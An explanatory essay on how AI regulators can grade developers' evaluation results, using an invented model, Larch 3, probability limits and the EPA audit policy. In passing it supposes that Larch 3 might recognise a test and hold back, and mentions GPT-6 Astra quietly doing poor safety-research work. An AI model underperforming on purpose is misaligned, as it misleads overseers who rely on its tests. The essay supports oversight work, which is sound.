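An official should grade one result at a time, for one claim and one decision, and never a whole system card. The official should first write down a claim no broader than the evidence supports and the decision that depends on it.

| Grade | When it applies | What the regulator may do | What it must write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight | The result would look much the same whether the claim was true or false | Leave the result out and ask for a better test | Why the test doesn't bear on the claim, and what kind of test would |
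| Lead for inquiry | The result bears on the claim, but missing details or an unexplained contradiction could change its meaning | Choose whom to inspect, send formal questions or order a test | The question, who must answer it and by when |
| Support alongside other evidence | The test is sound and the regulator knows how the developer ran and selected it, but nobody independent has confirmed the result | Rely on it together with evidence that is unlikely to share its errors | The other evidence, and whether the decision would change without this result |
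| Enough alone for a stated decision | Someone independent has confirmed the result or produced it, and the remaining doubt is within the limit for that decision | Make that decision and no other | The decision, the limit, the model version and what would end the reliance |

The worst answer determines the result's grade. If the test doesn't measure what the developer claims, the result gets no weight. If the developer hasn't disclosed something that could reverse the conclusion, such as the number of runs, the result is a lead at most. If the result favours the developer and no outsider has checked it, it is support at most. But an official can rely on a damaging result without an outside check if the developer could have hidden it.

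"No weight" doesn't mean the model is dangerous. A useless test leaves the official's estimate where it was before.

Many voluntary disclosures would only be leads for further questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 fact sheets that AI vendors had filled in for a coalition of US state and local governments. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. One vendor that did give a figure claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets fail as stand-alone assessments but work as a starting point for questions. For example, when a vendor writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, the agency can ask what the reviewers do. Developers of advanced models publish far more numbers than these vendors did, but a number is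 still only a lead if the developer doesn't explain how they got it.

### Thorough testing of the wrong thing

Suppose a developer sends its model a million harmful requests in English and gets no harmful answers. If nine in ten attackers write in other languages, and the model complies with half of their requests, the real failure rate is 45%. Testing only in English can't reveal this, however many requests the developer sends.

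Kaur (2026) argues more generally, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, that a clean record on test questions puts no upper limit on failures in real use unless someone shows how test results relate to real use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison can't show how much the tests differ from real attacks.

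An agency that averaged its marks would miss this kind of failure. A result marked 1 out of 5 for validity and 5 each for thoroughness and consistency would average 3.7, which looks fairly good. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which scores countries' AI rules, similarly notes that a high score for innovation does not make up for a low one for safety, and that two sets of rules can reach the same total with quite different strengths.

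Validity is usually a matter of degree, so an official should give a result no weight only if it would be about as likely whether the claim was true or false. A test of laboratory troubleshooting, for example, gives an official a little evidence about whether a model could help with weapons. Even a loosely related test can be a reason to investigate further. The developer can also raise the grade by doing more work on the connection between the test and the claim, as OpenAI did when it compared scores on its Respecting Warnings test with behaviour in real use. Running more of the same questions wouldn't have raised the grade.

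Thorough testing still counts in full towards a narrower claim. The million English requests are excellent evidence that the model refuses English requests of the kind the developer tried.

### Stakes and the limit

The grade a decision needs depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A lead is enough for choosing whom to inspect, because a mistake there does little harm. If an agency clears a model that can help cause a catastrophe, the harm could be enormous.

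Kaur gives a rule for setting the limit. Let *P* be the chance that the model is dangerous, and suppose that clearing a dangerous model does *L* times as much harm as delaying a harmless one. Clearing the model is expected to do no more harm than delaying it only if *P* × *L* ≤ 1 − *P*, which means *P* ≤ 1/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 19, the limit is 5%, and if *L* is 100, it is about 1%.

Nobody can measure *L* precisely, but a regulator that uses a limit is choosing a value for it. With a 5% limit, the regulator in effect treats a wrongful clearance as 19 times as bad as a wrongful delay. The regulator, not the developer, should make that choice and publish it before any results arrive.

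For some dangers, no published clean record can meet the limit. Kaur starts from even odds, sets *L* at 100 and calculates how many harmless answers in a row are needed. Concluding that a model gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time rather than 1% takes 915, and concluding that the rate is 0.005% rather than 0.01% takes 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. For rare catastrophic harms, then, an honest developer could still lack a result that is enough on its own.

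Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence much faster. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Three independent campaigns that all fail would meet the same standard. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the model's last answer.

Weak evidence can still justify a firm response, as in the GRADE system. An agency can reverse a short delay it ordered on weak evidence of danger, but removing a safeguard on weak evidence of safety may cause permanent damage. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends deeper audits where errors would be more severe or where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

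### An invented case

Larch, an invented developer, is about to release its model Larch 3. Larch reports that the model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help, based on the model's failure to break into a simulated one. The regulator in this example can order an outside test and delay the release, powers that many real agencies lack. The regulator's limit is 5%.

Before reading Larch's result, the regulator estimates from similar models that Larch's model has a 20% chance of having the capability. The simulated network has the defences that companies commonly use, so the test is relevant to the claim. Larch lists the model version, the tools and the time allowed, but not the number of runs. The regulator therefore treats the result as a lead and sends a formal question.

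Larch replies that it ran the test three times with different set-ups and kept the records of only the run it published. The regulator can now allow for the selection, assuming, as in the earlier calculation for selected results, that each run detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The chance that Larch 3 has the capability is then 10.9%. The result now counts as support, but it isn't enough to clear the model. Even a single run announced in advance would have left the chance at 5.3%, just over the limit.

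The regulator has an outside evaluator run a test that detects the capability in 90% of models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. Before the test starts, the regulator works out what each result would mean. Of 1,000 models like this one, about 98 dangerous and 799 harmless ones would have reached this stage.

- If the outside test is positive, the chance of danger rises to 52%. Nearly half of such alarms would be false, so the regulator would delay the release and repeat the test before doing anything more drastic.
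- If the outside test is negative, about 10 dangerous models and 719 harmless ones remain, and the chance falls to 1.3%.

The result is negative. Most of the reassurance comes from the outside test. That test is enough alone for this decision, because the regulator could have ignored Larch's result and still reached 2.7%. If the regulator had set *L* at 100, its limit would have been about 1%, and even the two results together would not have met it.

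If the evaluator were short of time and borrowed Larch's prompts and tools, it would probably miss many of the same models. If it missed half of the dangerous models that Larch's test had missed, about 49 would remain alongside the 719 harmless ones, and the chance that the model is dangerous would fall only to 6.4%. The evaluator would still report that it found no capability, but the regulator could not clear the model. To get below the limit, the outside test has to catch at least 62% of the dangerous models that Larch's test missed.

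To find out whether it does, the evaluator can use a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Suppose the test detects it in 18 of 20 runs on a reference model. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 68%, which would put the chance for Larch 3 at 4.1%, still under the limit. But if Larch 3 recognises the test and holds back, it could pass a test that catches the reference model every time.

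The false alarm rate matters too. If the outside test flagged 85% of harmless models as well as 90% of dangerous ones, a negative result would lower the chance only to 7.5%. Regulators therefore need evaluators to report both how often a test flags harmless models and how often its attacks succeed against dangerous ones.

### How far the starting estimate matters

Every figure in the case depends on the 20% starting estimate, which nobody can measure. The regulator should therefore repeat the calculation with other starting estimates.

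| Starting estimate | Larch's result only | Outside test only | Both | Both, if the outside test repeats Larch's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| 40% | 24.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% | 15.3% |
| 60% | 42.3% | 14.3% | 7.5% | 28.9% |

Officials who disagree about the starting estimate can often still agree on the decision. If the estimate is below about 10%, Larch's selected result alone is enough to bring it under the limit. If it is above 49%, both results together are not enough. Between 16% and 49%, the decision depends on whether the outside test was independent of Larch's, so the regulator should check that rather than argue about whether the estimate should be 20% or 30%.

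In the 40% row, the supporting result changes the decision. The outside test alone leaves the chance at 6.9%, and Larch's result lowers it to 3.5%. A regulator that cleared the model on this basis would have to admit that it needed the developer's own evidence to do so, and explain how it had allowed for the two missing runs.

An official who wanted to clear the model could also cheat by choosing a starting estimate of 5% after seeing the results. Someone should record the estimate, preferably with a range, and the reasons for it before anyone opens the system card. Larch should be able to challenge those reasons, for example by showing that the regulator chose the wrong models for comparison.

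### The statement of reasons

A regulator that clears Larch 3 could publish something like this:

> The authority will not delay the release of Larch 3 over the risk that the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Larch published a test in which the model failed to do this, but said in a formal reply that it had run the test three times and kept records of only one run. The authority assumed that Larch had published the most favourable run, and would not have cleared the model on that result alone. It ordered a test from an evaluator that Larch did not choose and that wrote its own prompts and tools. In trials, the evaluator detected the capability in 18 of 20 attempts on a model that has it, and wrongly reported it in 2 of 20 attempts on a model that lacks it. It did not find the capability in Larch 3. Before seeing either result, the authority estimated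 a 20% chance that the model had the capability. Its estimate is now 1.3%, below its 5% limit for this decision, and it would have reached the same decision from any starting estimate up to 49%. The main evidence that the model has the capability is that it completed four of the seven stages of the simulated attack, but it got no further when the evaluator gave it more time and different tools. This decision covers only this danger and the version and tools that the evaluator tested. It lapses if Larch retrains the model, gives it new tools or weakens its safeguards, or if the authority learns of a successful attack.

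Readers who think 20% is too low can substitute their own figure. The statement also gives the evidence against the decision, which a court reviewing a federal agency's choice would expect. The authority didn't rely on Larch's opinion that the risk is acceptable, so it doesn't mention that opinion.

The last paragraph of the statement covers later changes to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings include the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. If the authority changes its mind, it should publish a new statement and leave the old one in place so that readers can see what changed.

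If the evaluator had borrowed Larch's prompts, the statement would give an estimate of 6.4% and announce a delay until someone had run an independent test. It should also make clear that the delay doesn't mean the authority has found Larch 3 to be dangerous.

### Companies that reported their own violations

Developers will read statements like this one before they decide what to publish next. The best evidence on how companies and regulators respond to voluntary disclosure comes from pollution control. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy in 1995. Under the policy, the EPA can reduce or waive the penalty for a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy from 1997 to 2003.

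*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied whether these facilities then behaved better, and whether inspectors treated them differently. It matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had not. The matched facilities had identical numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The facilities that disclosed went on to have 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals and 17% fewer inspections than their matches, although the EPA had not promised to inspect them less.

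The averages combine two groups with very different results. After disclosing, facilities with clean recent records had 23% fewer accidental releases and 23% fewer inspections. Facilities with recent violations showed no detectable improvement, and inspectors visited them no less often. Inspectors seem to have interpreted the same disclosure differently depending on the company's past. In interviews, one inspector said disclosure would make her less suspicious, while another thought a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making others elsewhere.

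Toffel and Short (2011) concluded in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that the improvement suggested the lighter enforcement was warranted. But the study wasn't an experiment, so a new manager could have caused both the disclosure and the improvement. The release figures also came from the companies' own reports.

Other research suggests that companies were more willing to confess small violations. *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had not used it and had been caught breaking environmental law. Companies tended to use the policy for failures to report information, and less for the more serious violations of emissions limits or permits. This may be partly because, as Toffel and Short note, the policy didn't cover violations that had caused serious harm or might have put the public or the environment in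 imminent danger.

Researchers disagree about whether inspections encourage disclosure. *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that they do, but it cites an earlier study, Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008), as linking disclosure with more inspections and enforcement. The choice of comparison group may explain some of the conflict. Inspectors presumably caught many of the 551 companies that hadn't disclosed, so those companies had probably been inspected often, and comparing disclosers with them could hide the effect of inspections.

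An AI regulator can fairly safely conclude that an admission is more informative when it comes from a company whose earlier statements have held up, and that it doesn't show the company has nothing worse to admit. Beyond that the analogy weakens, because the EPA was rewarding confessions of illegal conduct, whereas most published AI results are favourable to the developer. The closest equivalent is a result the developer would have preferred to hide. The EPA also had years of inspection records for telling good companies from bad, and AI regulators are only beginning to build theirs.

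### What weighing does to later publishing

If a regulator gave published results no weight, Larch would face the same 20% estimate whatever it published. Publishing would still take staff time, give information to rivals and expose Larch to lawsuits. Larch would probably keep publishing the scores that attract customers and stop publishing the rest. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk, competition and weak incentives already limit what vendors tell governments.

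Giving too much credit would invite reports written for show. Toffel and Short use the economic theory of signals to explain this problem. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if the bad ones would find it too burdensome to send. Most voluntary environmental programmes are easy to join, so regulators learn little about a company from its membership. Reporting a violation is riskier, because it invites the regulator to look more closely.

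Credit should therefore depend on things that would be costly for a careless developer:

- announcing the number of runs before testing;
- publishing a result that hurts a planned release;
- keeping records that an inspector can check at random.

If Larch had announced three runs in advance, got negative results on all of them, and shown that it had varied its prompts enough to keep their errors separate, it could have brought the estimate well under the limit. The regulator could then have cleared the model without an outside test, saving Larch weeks.

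The regulator must also avoid penalising developers for disclosing how many times they ran a test. Larch's estimate was 10.9% because it reported three runs. If the regulator assumed that a developer that gave no number had run the test once, that developer's estimate would be 5.3%, and companies would quickly learn not to report the number. An unstated number should therefore count against the developer at least as much as any number it might plausibly have reported. If the regulator assumes ten runs, the estimate is 18.2%, so Larch does better by reporting its three.

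Rewarding developers for publishing evaluations won't by itself bring out the worst results. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how buyers fare when sellers know more about an AI system than buyers do, reports that when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier products tended to disclose and makers of worse ones often didn't. Compulsory labels made the bad qualities visible. But compulsory publication can also distort behaviour. Public report cards for healthcare providers influenced patients' choices, but also gave providers a reason to select patients who would make their results look better. A developer might similarly drop a hard test, so an agency that rewards good scores should also track which tests each developer has stopped running.

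### Scores or overall judgement

Agencies could grade results by filling in a scoring sheet or by weighing everything together. With a scoring sheet, officials have to treat similar results alike, developers know in advance what will count, and others can check the record. But the people who write the sheet can't anticipate everything. A checklist written before September 2026 would probably have had no line for a model that quietly does poor work on safety research without refusing, as GPT-6 Astra did.

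Officials using overall judgement can take such surprises into account, but nobody can easily tell whether they weighed the evidence or merely liked the conclusion. Similarly, thezvi complains that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides by feel. Goodwin and Holm found that agencies won about as often whether or not judges used Skidmore, which suggests that decision-makers can recite factors without changing the outcome.

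*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, shows how to reduce discretion in scoring. It rates how good a safeguard appears to be and separately records the level of evidence for that rating. A strong safeguard that the developer has only described keeps its high rating but gets a low evidence level, E1. Evidence from code or configuration usually gets E2, and evidence from running the system gets higher levels. Judges don't choose the level, because it depends on where the evidence is found. The levels are ranked but aren't probabilities, and officials should treat the four grades the same way. "Support" is a better grade than "lead", but it doesn't mean 75% certain.

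An agency can also measure how consistently its officials grade. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* recommends having two evaluators score the same material and calculating their agreement before they discuss it. It suggests using weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. In the unweighted version, if two officials give the same grade to 70% of results and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The weighted version treats a disagreement between "lead" and "support" as less serious than one between "no weight" and "enough alone".

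Rules should probably set the maximum grade a result can get, without using a total score. An official could lower a grade by giving a written reason. Raising one above the maximum should also require the agreement of a colleague who hasn't worked on the case, because pressure from a developer would show up in these decisions.

The agency should then check whether its grades distinguish more reliable results from less reliable ones. Each year it could review the results it graded and count how many were contradicted by later evidence. If results graded as support turn out wrong as often as those graded as leads, the agency should change its criteria.
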